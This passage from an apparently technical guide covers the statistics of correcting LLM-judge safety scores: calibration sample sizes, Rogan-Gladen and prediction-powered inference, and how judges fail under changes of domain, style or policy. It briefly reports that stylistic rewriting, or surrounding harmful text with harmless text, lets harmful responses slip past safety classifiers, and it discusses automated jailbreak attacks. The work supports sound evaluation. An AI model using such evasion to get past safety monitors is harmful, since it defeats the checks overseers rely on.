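The formula comes from the delta method, which estimates how much the corrected score changes when one of its inputs is slightly off. In the running example, an error of one percentage point in the specificity changes the corrected score by about 1.1 points, while the same error in the sensitivity changes it by only 0.1 points, because there are few unsafe responses to miss. Each term in the brackets is the sampling variance of one input, scaled by the square of that input's effect on the score.

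The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for two calibration samples of 200 items.

| Corpus size | 100 safe, 100 unsafe | 180 safe, 20 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.66 | 2.23 |
| 10,000 | 2.40 | 1.91 |
| 100,000 | 2.37 | 1.87 |
| No limit | 2.37 | 1.87 |

Increasing the corpus from 10,000 to 100,000 responses reduces the error by at most 0.04 points, because the corpus size N appears only in the first term, which is already tiny at 10,000. The other two terms depend on the human labels, so scoring more responses with the model cannot reduce the error below the minimum set by those terms. Halving that minimum takes four times as many labels.

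Testers usually publish an interval that omits this floor, here 11.4% to 12.6%. With 180 safe and 20 unsafe calibration items, Lee and colleagues' interval for the corrected score runs from 4.1% to 12.3%. It is more than six times as wide and more accurately reflects what 200 labels can establish.

Their interval modifies the plain formula slightly by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, which prevents a small sample from making the judge look perfect. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, this interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every prevalence they tried, while the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained it.

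### How to divide the labels between safe and unsafe items

An even split looks fair but does worse than 180 and 20 here, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the best split:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

For the running example, the ratio is about 5.2, or 168 safe items and 32 unsafe ones. Testers don't know the error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten items of each kind to get rough values for the rule.

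The rule assumes a fairly accurate judge and uses the flagged share in place of the true share. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 178 safe and 22 unsafe items instead. Both splits give the corrected score a standard error of about 1.9 points, but the split with 32 unsafe items is better because it measures sensitivity more precisely.

Testers can't pick out 32 unsafe responses in advance, because they learn which responses are unsafe only after people have read them. At a prevalence of 8.2%, they would have to draw about 390 responses at random to find 32 unsafe ones. Screening for likely unsafe responses is quicker, but testers then have to weight the results.

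### The number of labels matters more than their share of the corpus

A random sample of 192 responses measures a judge's agreement about equally well whether the corpus has two thousand responses or two million. Many papers report the calibration sample as a percentage of the corpus, which can make a 10% sample look thorough and a 1% sample look careless regardless of how many responses each contains.

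The share of the corpus that testers label has a small effect on precision. When they draw n items from a corpus of N without replacement, the finite population correction multiplies the standard error by √[(N − n)/(N − 1)]. For the 192 of 1,920 responses in STREAM's example answer, this factor is 0.95, which lowers the standard error at 90% agreement from 2.17 to 2.05 percentage points. The table compares labelling a fixed number of items with labelling a fixed share.

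| Corpus size | Standard error with 192 labels | Standard error with 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.70 points | 4.03 points (50 labels) |
| 1,920 | 2.05 points | 2.05 points (192 labels) |
| 19,200 | 2.15 points | 0.65 points (1,920 labels) |
| 192,000 | 2.16 points | 0.21 points (19,200 labels) |

A 10% sampling rule therefore produces too few labels for small evaluations and more than necessary for large ones. Protocols should instead specify a number of labels, or better, a number of unsafe labels.

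*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* sampled 270 responses, an unusually large 18.8% of its dataset. Even so, correcting for that share narrows the 95% interval around its 86.7% agreement only from about 4.1 percentage points either side to 3.7.

Testers should also apply the finite-population correction only to claims about the corpus in hand. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* has human labels for all 54 of its responses, so the agreement on those 54 has no sampling error. Estimating how the same judge would do on new responses still requires the ordinary, uncorrected interval.

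### What recent sample sizes can establish

Sample sizes in recent papers differ by more than a factor of ten and have little to do with the size of the evaluation. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* used 36 rated items to build a judge that then scored 90,000 replies. The researchers acknowledge that 36 cases cannot cover all the stylistic variation in those replies. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) checked their judges on 80 samples, in a study where 15 models each answered about 41,000 prompts.

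*Intent Laundering* (2026), a critique of safety datasets, used 100 random responses. Two multilingual studies each used 185 responses. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) drew its 185 from 6,830 eligible responses, and *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) oversampled unsafe ones.

The table shows what each sample size could establish if the judge and the human labels agreed on exactly 90% of a random sample. The last column assumes that 10% of the items are unsafe and that the judge catches 90% of them.

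| Items | Used in | 95% interval for agreement | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* | 76% to 96% | 40% to 99% |
| 54 | *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* | 79% to 96% | 48% to 99% |
| 80 | *Chain of Risk* | 81% to 95% | 56% to 98% |
| 100 | *Intent Laundering* | 83% to 94% | 60% to 98% |
| 185 | *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* and *Single Canonical Prompts* | 85% to 94% | 69% to 97% |
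| 300 | *DailySafe* | 86% to 93% | 74% to 97% |
| 500 | Lin and colleagues | 87% to 92% | 79% to 96% |

The results in *Intent Laundering* can be used to check the table. Its judge agreed with the experts on 90 of 100 responses, and the researchers computed an interval of 83% to 95% by resampling the data.

The estimates in the agreement column look reassuringly precise from about 100 items upwards, but those in the sensitivity column do not. A sample of 500 with 50 unsafe items measures sensitivity no more precisely than a sample of 50 measures agreement.

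In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the main judge agreed with the human reference on unsafe compliance for 178 of 185 responses, or 96%, with six false alarms and one miss. Together with the published kappa of 0.780, these counts imply that only 15 of the 185 responses were unsafe. The judge caught 14 of them, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The paper also reports an interval for kappa, from 0.594 to 0.914, which shows readers how uncertain the agreement estimate is.

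*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for embodied AI, has a sample of 400 and reports how often each judge passes a response that two human experts failed. That rate is calculated from 156 responses in one part of the benchmark and 51 in the other. If a judge passed 5 of the 51, the interval for its miss rate would run from about 4% to 21%.

Testers can also make a sample look larger by counting several scores for each response. In *Chain of Risk*, the judges and three human annotators scored each of the 80 samples on 20 safety principles, which makes 1,600 scores, but the overall safety verdict is still based on 80 samples. Scores for the same text are also related. If their correlation were 0.3, the 1,600 scores would carry about as much information as 240 independent ones.

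Missing verdicts shrink a sample too. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for multimodal safety tests, collected 170 items, oversampling rare kinds of response. The judge had no valid verdict for 30 of them because a content policy had blocked them, so the comparison covers 140.

### When the judge makes no mistakes in the sample

The variance formula understates the uncertainty when a judge catches every unsafe response in a small sample. With q₁ at 100%, the sensitivity term becomes zero, as if the testers knew that the judge never misses an unsafe response.

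The **rule of three** gives a more sensible limit. If people label m responses unsafe and the judge catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/m, with 95% confidence. This is because a judge with miss rate x catches all m with probability (1 − x)^m, which falls to 5% when x is roughly 3/m. For 20 unsafe responses the rule gives 15% (the exact figure is 13.9%), so a judge that catches all 20 could still have a sensitivity as low as about 86%.

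The same rule applies to the responses that the judge passed, which is useful when the headline score is very low. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 10,000 responses, and people read a random 300 of the remaining 9,950 and find nothing unsafe. Up to 1% of those 9,950 could be unsafe, or about 100 responses, twice as many as the judge flagged. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, people would have to read about 3,000 without finding any unsafe ones.

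In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) presents a statistics package called evalstats and warns that it currently treats 100% agreement in the sample as proof of a perfect judge. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set for each condition, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them. Lee and colleagues' adjustment has a similar effect. When the judge catches 20 out of 20 positive items, it uses a sensitivity of 21/22, or 95.5%, rather than 100%.

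### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the two error rates from a random calibration sample but not the share of responses that people found unsafe, even though that share is itself an estimate of the prevalence. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a newer method, uses both the error rates and the share.

Suppose the testers in the running example draw 200 responses at random. People label 20 of them unsafe, and the judge flags 18 of these along with 9 safe ones. The human labels alone put the prevalence at 10%. The judge flagged 27 responses, or 13.5%, so in this sample it overstated the prevalence by 3.5 points. Plain PPI subtracts that from the corpus score:

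12% − (13.5% − 10%) = 8.5%

The tuned form, usually written PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

10% + λ × (12% − 13.5%)

The judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the corpus, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly too many unsafe responses. The weight λ controls how much the testers correct for this. With λ = 0 they ignore the judge, and with λ = 1 they get plain PPI. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels, and here it is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 9.0%.

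*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two possible verdicts and a large sample, the tuned form is equivalent to a much simpler calculation. People confirmed 18 of the 27 flags and overturned 2 of the 173 passes. The model flagged 12% of the corpus and passed 88%, so the corrected rate is 12% × 18/27 + 88% × 2/173, again 9.0%. Testers who distrust a tuning parameter can use this version and show every step.

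The next table gives the expected standard errors, in percentage points, with 200 random labels and a corpus of 10,000. The judge is the same throughout.

| True prevalence | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Plain PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 1.85 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 8.2% | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.37 |
| 20% | 2.83 | 2.03 | 1.78 | 1.65 |

At an unsafe rate of 8.2%, the Rogan-Gladen correction is barely more precise than ignoring the judge's 10,000 verdicts and averaging the human labels. At 2%, it is nearly twice as imprecise as that average. Tuned PPI is the most precise method in every row, though its advantage over the human labels alone is small at 2%. All the figures in the 2% row are rough because the sample contains only about four unsafe items.

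These rankings hold for other judges too. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard estimator improves on the tuned form. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using a random 10% as the calibration sample. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. An interval 90 points wide is almost uninformative, but the judges were poor and each calibration sample had fewer than 50 labels.

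Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats human labels alone. For the judge in the running example, the prevalence must be between about 8% and 87%, even with an unlimited corpus. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, or the correction won't beat human labels alone at any prevalence. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, which compares chatbot answers by popular vote, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough. Neither benchmark tests safety. Many safety evaluations have a prevalence below 8%, where the correction needs a judge with very few false alarms.

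### The price of the extra precision

PPI needs a calibration sample with the same prevalence as the corpus, which in practice means a random sample of it. Suppose the testers instead use 100 safe and 100 unsafe items, and the judge flags 5 of the safe ones and 90 of the unsafe ones. Plain PPI then raises the 12% score to 14.5% when it should lower it, and the calculation from confirmed flags and overturned passes gives 19.7%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 8.2%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many items of each kind the sample contains.

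This is Lee and colleagues' main argument for the older method. In their simulation, they held the corpus's true accuracy at 50% and varied the calibration set's from 25% to 75%. Of the estimators they compared, including PPI, only theirs remained unbiased. The result assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

Testers who drew the sample themselves can choose a correction fairly easily. They should use tuned PPI for a random sample of the corpus and Rogan-Gladen for a sample built to contain a set number of unsafe items. If they drew fixed numbers of flagged and passed responses, they can apply the confirmed and overturned shares directly to the corpus totals. With 100 of each, the standard error in the running example is only about 1.0 point, although a single miss among the passed responses shifts the estimate by 0.9 points.

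Arawjo gives a convenient way to express what the judge adds, as an effective number of human labels:

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

Here m is the number of random human labels, N is the size of the corpus, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the running example ρ² is about 0.52, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as about 405 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. Like kappa, ρ² falls as unsafe responses become rarer. The same judge reaches 0.67 when 20% of responses are unsafe but only 0.23 when 2% are.

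Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and never fewer than 15. These numbers come from simulations of AI evaluations in general and are much too low for rare harms. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none of them.

It makes more sense to choose the number of human labels based on the precision that the decision requires, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a framework for doing so. In the running example, an interval of plus or minus two points requires about 380 randomly sampled human labels with tuned PPI, about 760 without the judge, and about 830 with Rogan-Gladen.

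The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulated comparisons, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, yet about 37% of statistical tests on its raw verdicts found a difference that didn't exist, when only 5% should have.

### When the correction fails

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator.

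Some judges used in safety work are this weak. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, tested several judges on 35,508 responses. Qwen3Guard, a model built for safety classification, flagged 45% of the unsafe responses and 7% of the safe ones, for a J of 0.39. It also labels some responses as disputed, and counting those as unsafe raised the two rates to 60% and 15%, and J to 0.45.

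With 200 random labels and a prevalence of 10%, the corrected score would have a standard error of 5.3 points under the stricter reading of the judge's verdicts and 5.9 under the looser one. Human labels alone would give 2.1. The looser reading does worse despite its higher J because, when harm is rare, the extra false alarms reduce precision more than the extra correct detections improve it. Tuned PPI would give about 2.0 under either reading because it gives the judge's verdicts little weight.

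*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even more extreme case outside safety. When Mistral Large judged one model's answers to biology exam questions, J was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Since that interval includes zero, the data can't rule out a judge that does no better than chance, and the corrected score is close to meaningless. The same judge reached 0.38 on another model's answers, so sharing one calibration between tested models is risky. When J is low, Fiedler advises treating all the estimates with more caution, rather than simply switching to another formula.

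A corrected score can be further from the truth than the raw one, and Fiedler cites a 2003 epidemiology result that shows this. For the judge in the running example, it happens when about a third of responses are unsafe, because false alarms and misses then cancel out. The raw score is accurate to about half a point at that rate, while correcting it with 200 random labels introduces an error of about 2 points. Testers still need the calibration to find out whether they are near that rate, so it is sensible to publish both scores.

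Too few unsafe responses in the calibration sample cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the sample in the running example contains only four. The corrected score is 7.4% if the judge catches all four and 15.6% if it catches two, so the judge's verdicts on just two responses can double the score. With so few unsafe responses, testers should either label more responses or report the human labels alone with a wide interval.

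The formula also returns a negative share whenever the judge flags fewer responses than its measured false alarm rate would produce in an entirely safe corpus. Lin and colleagues' judge had a specificity of 86% (a false alarm rate of 14%) and a sensitivity of 98% on their mixed sample of 500. If a judge with those rates flagged only 3% of another model's responses, the formula would give −13%.

Lee and colleagues truncate their interval at 0% and 100%. That is reasonable when chance has pushed an estimate slightly outside that range, but reporting −13% as 0% would hide the fact that the judge's specificity on that model is clearly not 86%. Testers who get such a value should publish it unchanged and then label a new sample from that model.

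## Whether a calibration from one domain carries over to another

Suppose the judge's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the running example were measured on a sample of medical advice, and the next evaluation concerns customer service calls. A team would want to reuse these rates to save days of labelling, but the correction formula would not show that they came from a different domain.

### Three kinds of change

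A calibration carries over most easily when only prevalence changes. Suppose 8% of responses are unsafe in one corpus and 2% in another, but the unsafe responses are of the same kind in both, and so are the safe ones. Sensitivity and specificity then carry over, so the Rogan-Gladen correction still works with the values already measured. Kappa and percent agreement don't carry over, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs labels from the new corpus.

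But prevalence rarely changes without the mix of harms changing too, and that can change the judge's sensitivity. Suppose a judge catches 98% of blatant harm and 60% of subtle harm. If four in five unsafe responses in the calibration sample are blatant, its sensitivity is 90%. In a domain where only three in ten are blatant, its sensitivity is 71%, even though its detection rate for each kind of harm hasn't changed. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, real judges are generally poor at recognising safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better with explicit harm such as violence.

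Responses in the new domain may also be longer, in another language, written as fiction, or transcribed from speech. These differences can raise or lower either error rate, because a judge may rely partly on surface features that happen to accompany safe responses in one domain but not in another.

A change of policy is more fundamental because it changes what the human labels mean. One policy may let a chatbot for pharmacists state a drug's maximum dose, while another may forbid a children's homework helper from doing so. The old labels then don't show whether a response meets the new policy, so people have to label even the same responses again under the new rubric. Testers also can't assume that the judge will follow the new policy.

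| What changes | Sensitivity and specificity | Kappa and percent agreement | Old human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | Carry over | Change | Still valid |
| Kind or style of response | No guarantee | No guarantee | Valid, but for the old kind of response |
| Policy | No guarantee | No guarantee | No longer valid |

### The running example with the wrong specificity

Suppose the customer service corpus also has 10,000 responses, of which 823 are unsafe, the same 8.2% as before. The judge still catches 90% of the unsafe responses, but its specificity falls to 85%. The drop is realistic, since switching on the agents' memory caused a similar one in *Remembering More, Risking More*.

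| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would label unsafe | 741 | 82 | 823 |
| People would label safe | 1,377 | 7,800 | 9,177 |
| Total | 2,118 | 7,882 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 21.2% of the responses. The testers apply the old calibration and get (0.212 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 19.1%, which is more than twice the true share. With the correct specificity of 0.85, the formula gives (0.212 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 8.3%.

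The confidence interval doesn't reveal the mistake. With the original 180 safe and 20 unsafe calibration items, the plain interval runs from about 14.7% to 23.4%, well above the true share. More labels from the medical sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If the company published both corrected scores, readers would conclude that its customer service model was more than twice as unsafe as its medical one, even though they are equally safe.

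Fiedler derives a formula for this kind of error. With t as the true share of unsafe responses, a large calibration sample gives

error = [t × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − t) × (change in specificity)] / J

where J comes from the old rates, and each change is the new rate minus the old one. Here the error is 0.918 × 0.10 / 0.85, or 10.8 points. A ten-point fall in sensitivity would have shifted the score by only about one point, so testers who borrow a calibration when harm is rare are relying mainly on the specificity.

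The next table shows what happens for other values of the true specificity, with 8.2% of responses unsafe throughout.

| True specificity in the new domain | Raw score | Score corrected with the old 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 16.6% | 13.6% |
| 85% | 21.2% | 19.0% |

In the first row, the judge is better than the testers think, and the correction makes the score less accurate. The raw score is one point too high, and the corrected score is more than three points too low.

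### When only the style changes

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested the effect of style alone. They took 100 model responses, half of them harmful, and had another language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person then labelled the rewritten responses and agreed with at least 99% of the original labels, so the rewriting had not changed which responses were harmful. Four judge models built for safety classification scored every version. The table compares the original responses with the stories.

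| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, story | Specificity, original | Specificity, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 90% | 96% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 88% | 82% |

The jump of up to 0.24 that the paper highlights is the rise in the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it missed. The classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were written as stories. Its false alarms fell, so its accuracy dropped by only eight points. Two other judges also became more lenient, while LLaMA Guard became slightly stricter. Each rate comes from 50 responses, so a shift of two to six points could easily be chance, but twelve extra misses are unlikely to be.

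A shift like this can make a corrected score less accurate than the raw one. Suppose a team calibrates the HarmBench classifier on ordinary replies and then evaluates a storytelling app where 20% of the responses are harmful. The classifier would flag 24% of all responses. Correcting this figure with the rates for ordinary replies gives (0.24 − 0.22) / 0.66, or 3%, which is 17 points from the true rate, compared with four points for the raw score.

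Eiras and colleagues also tested text designed to mislead the judge. When they surrounded the harmful material with harmless material, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, missed all 50 harmful responses. Calibrating a judge on ordinary responses therefore doesn't show how accurate it will be on responses designed to fool it.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied surface features that a judge might use as a shortcut. They asked 11 judge models to pick the safer of two equally safe responses, which were identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always picked the response with the apology, Command R tended to pick the one without it, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference. In a more realistic test, where the two responses came from different models, adding apologies to one model's responses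 shifted that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

These numbers come from pairwise comparisons, so they don't convert into sensitivity or specificity, but they suggest why good agreement in one domain might not carry over to another. If most of the safe responses in a calibration sample open with an apology, a judge can match the human labels just by detecting apologies. It will then make mistakes in a domain where models decline without apologising, or apologise and then help. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher human agreement were not necessarily more robust to such features. Panels of several judges were more robust, but even the best panel was affected by them.

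### Several changes at once

The most discouraging results come from Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with four automated attack methods. A screening judge scored all the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged, producing 6,642 labels. People considered 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful.

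The researchers then balanced the sample for each combination of model and attack, so that guessing would be right half the time, and tested four other specialised judges on it. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses and as many as 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Another judge, JailJudge, ranked a harmful Llama response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, so a different threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much.

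The effect of the attack also depended on the model. Direct requests were among the hardest cases to judge when Llama answered them and considerably easier when the larger Gemma did. Testers therefore can't estimate a judge's error by measuring it separately for each model and each attack and adding the two effects.

People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, so these accuracies don't measure how well the judges would do on a whole corpus. Suppose a screening judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, people would call 220 of those harmful, and the other 9,000 are plain refusals. A second judge that passes every refusal and labels the 1,000 flagged responses at random, with even odds, would have a specificity of 96% and would agree with people on 95% of the corpus. It would still miss half of the harmful responses, and only 22% of its flags would be right. The high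 agreement in earlier validation studies and the near-chance results here can therefore both be correct.

Part of the disagreement may also come from different scoring policies. The raters counted partial compliance as harmful, even with caveats, and ignored whether the instructions would work. The four judges are specialised classifiers, developed separately with their own definitions.

The errors can still change which attack looks most effective. Some attacks make thousands of attempts at each request and count as successful if the judge flags any of them, so the judge has thousands of chances to flag one wrongly. In one comparison, an attack of this type had the highest raw success rate but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the share of flags that were right.

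Schwinn and colleagues found that checking a judge against other judges in a new domain can't reliably replace checking it against people. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with the human labels. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%, so the judges seem to make many of the same mistakes.

### When the policy changes

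A team moving to a new domain usually rewrites the rubric and assumes that the judge follows it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study kept the material fixed and changed the policy. One new policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. A stricter one classified every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even neutral information, so a question about where to find help with self-harm would count as unsafe.

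Following the new policies on a set of French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese material required changing more than 15% of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 points. Removing the safety definition from the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy under the standard policy, evidently because the judges had already learned a matching policy in training.

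A judge can agree closely with people under a conventional policy without using the rubric at all. Anyone who relies on the human agreement figure won't be able to detect this until the policy departs from convention.

An invented example shows the effect on a corrected score. Under the old policy, 10% of responses are unsafe, and a stricter policy classifies another 15% as unsafe. The judge flags 90% of the first group but only a third of the second, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 56% under the new policy. If its specificity is still 95%, it flags 17.8% of all responses. Correcting that figure with the old calibration gives an estimate of 15.0% unsafe, while the true share is 25%.

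Two further experiments help to explain why the judges didn't adapt. In the first, only ball sports counted as unsafe. Most judges applied this rule perfectly, so they could follow an unfamiliar definition. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged between 15% and 45% of the material that was harmful in the ordinary sense but had nothing to do with sport. In the second, Alloula and colleagues kept the new policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still fewer than the policies required. Neutral labels are easy to try, but they change the judge's prompt, so the testers would have to recalibrate the judge as if it were new.

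Judges can also change their verdicts when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges on records of agents at work. Such rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs, and between 18% and 43% of all flips were on unambiguous cases. The judges reacted about as strongly to rewording as to real changes in strictness. A change in verdicts after a rubric edit therefore doesn't show that the judge understood the edit.

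*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much a benchmark score depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored six models' responses to 400 harmful requests using 12 different prompts, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Most of the variation came from rephrasing, and asking the judge to assess each claim separately mattered much less. The effect also varied widely by subject. The rate moved by up to 39.6 points on copyright requests and not at all on harassment requests, where the judge never flagged a response.

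Zhang had no human labels, so couldn't determine which prompt was most accurate. But when two prompts give rates of 13% and 38% on the same responses, they can't have the same error rates. A calibration therefore applies only to a judge model together with the exact text of its prompt, and it doesn't carry over if a team keeps the model but tidies up the rubric for a new domain.

### Two kinds of customer service call

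Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared two domains that an outsider might treat as one, using 120 voice-agent conversations about retail orders and 122 about telecom faults. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored them using the same rubric definitions as the three human annotators. The table shows average scores for two safety measures, with human scores from the annotator the study used as its baseline.

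| Measure | Domain | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action safety | Retail | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Irreversible action safety | Telecom | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Safety recall | Retail | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Safety recall | Telecom | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A team that calibrated GPT-4.1 on retail calls would find human scores for irreversible action safety about 1.36 times the judge's. Applying that factor to telecom calls predicts a human score of 0.27, but the actual score is 0.99. The other two annotators also gave telecom calls high safety scores, so one unusual rater doesn't explain the gap.

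Singh and colleagues have a plausible explanation. In some telecom cases, such as a locked SIM card, the safe action is to hand the caller over to a person. The judges sometimes credited the agent for this and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the task. The rubric had the same wording in both domains, but it was ambiguous about handovers, which matter much more in telecom. Clearer wording on handovers might close more of the gap than any statistical correction.

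The researchers consider a linear correction reasonable for retail, where human and judge scores across ten measures correlated at 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5, compared with 0.30 and 0.59 in telecom. These correlations provide less support than they appear to, partly because one of the ten measures counts conversation turns and has much larger values than the rest. Without it, the retail correlations fall to about 0.70 and 0.76, and the telecom ones are 0.43 and 0.44. A correlation across the averages of ten different measures also can't show whether rescaling one of them would give the right score for a new set of retail calls. The direct comparison of safety scores is more convincing, and it shows that a correction for one kind of call can fail badly on another.

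### One calibration for two tested models

A change of domain can also happen inside a single evaluation, even when testers compare two models on the same prompts with the same judge. Fiedler shows that if testers label only one model's responses and use the judge's error rates on those responses for both models, they can confidently conclude that the worse model is better.

With a shared calibration, most of the correction cancels out when testers subtract one corrected score from the other:

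corrected gap = (raw score of A − raw score of B) / J

As long as J is positive, dividing by it can't change the order of the models. If the raw scores rank the models wrongly, the corrected scores will too, and the gap between the models will be larger (two and a half times as large when J is 0.4).

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and a judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared calibration used only Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the established model and Gemma a new one with no labels. The table shows the biology results with Mistral Large as the judge.

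| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw judge score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

Gemma was the better model, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind Qwen (95% interval −49 to −19). The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and the shared calibration counted Gemma's rejected correct answers as wrong.

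Separate calibrations removed the false confidence but left an interval from −64 to +53, too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI got the direction right with half as many labels, but its interval, from about +6 to +24, was too high to include the true gap. Fiedler generally prefers tuned PPI for comparisons.

The same could easily happen in a safety evaluation. Suppose 8% of model A's responses are unsafe and 10% of model B's. Model A explains its refusals at length, and the judge sometimes flags these explanations because of their topic, as Lin and colleagues' judge did. The judge's specificity is therefore 90% on A and 95% on B, while its sensitivity is 90% on both. If the testers calibrate only on B, the corrected unsafe rates are 13.4% for A and 10.0% for B, so A wrongly appears less safe than B because the judge flagged its explanations.

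To catch this, Fiedler proposes measuring J separately for each tested model and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against sharing. In biology with Mistral Large, ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. Fiedler cautions that an interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing. The check also requires labels for both models, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

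The diagnostic can miss cases where a shared calibration fails. Fiedler reports results for four subjects with two judges each. In six of these eight combinations, the interval from the shared calibration missed the true gap between the models, but the interval for ΔJ excluded zero in only two of the six. In engineering with Mistral Large, for example, the true gap was 1.2 points and the shared calibration gave 20.8, yet the interval for ΔJ included zero. The judge had caught 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, but it had also accepted somewhat more of Gemma's correct answers, so the two differences partly cancelled in ΔJ.

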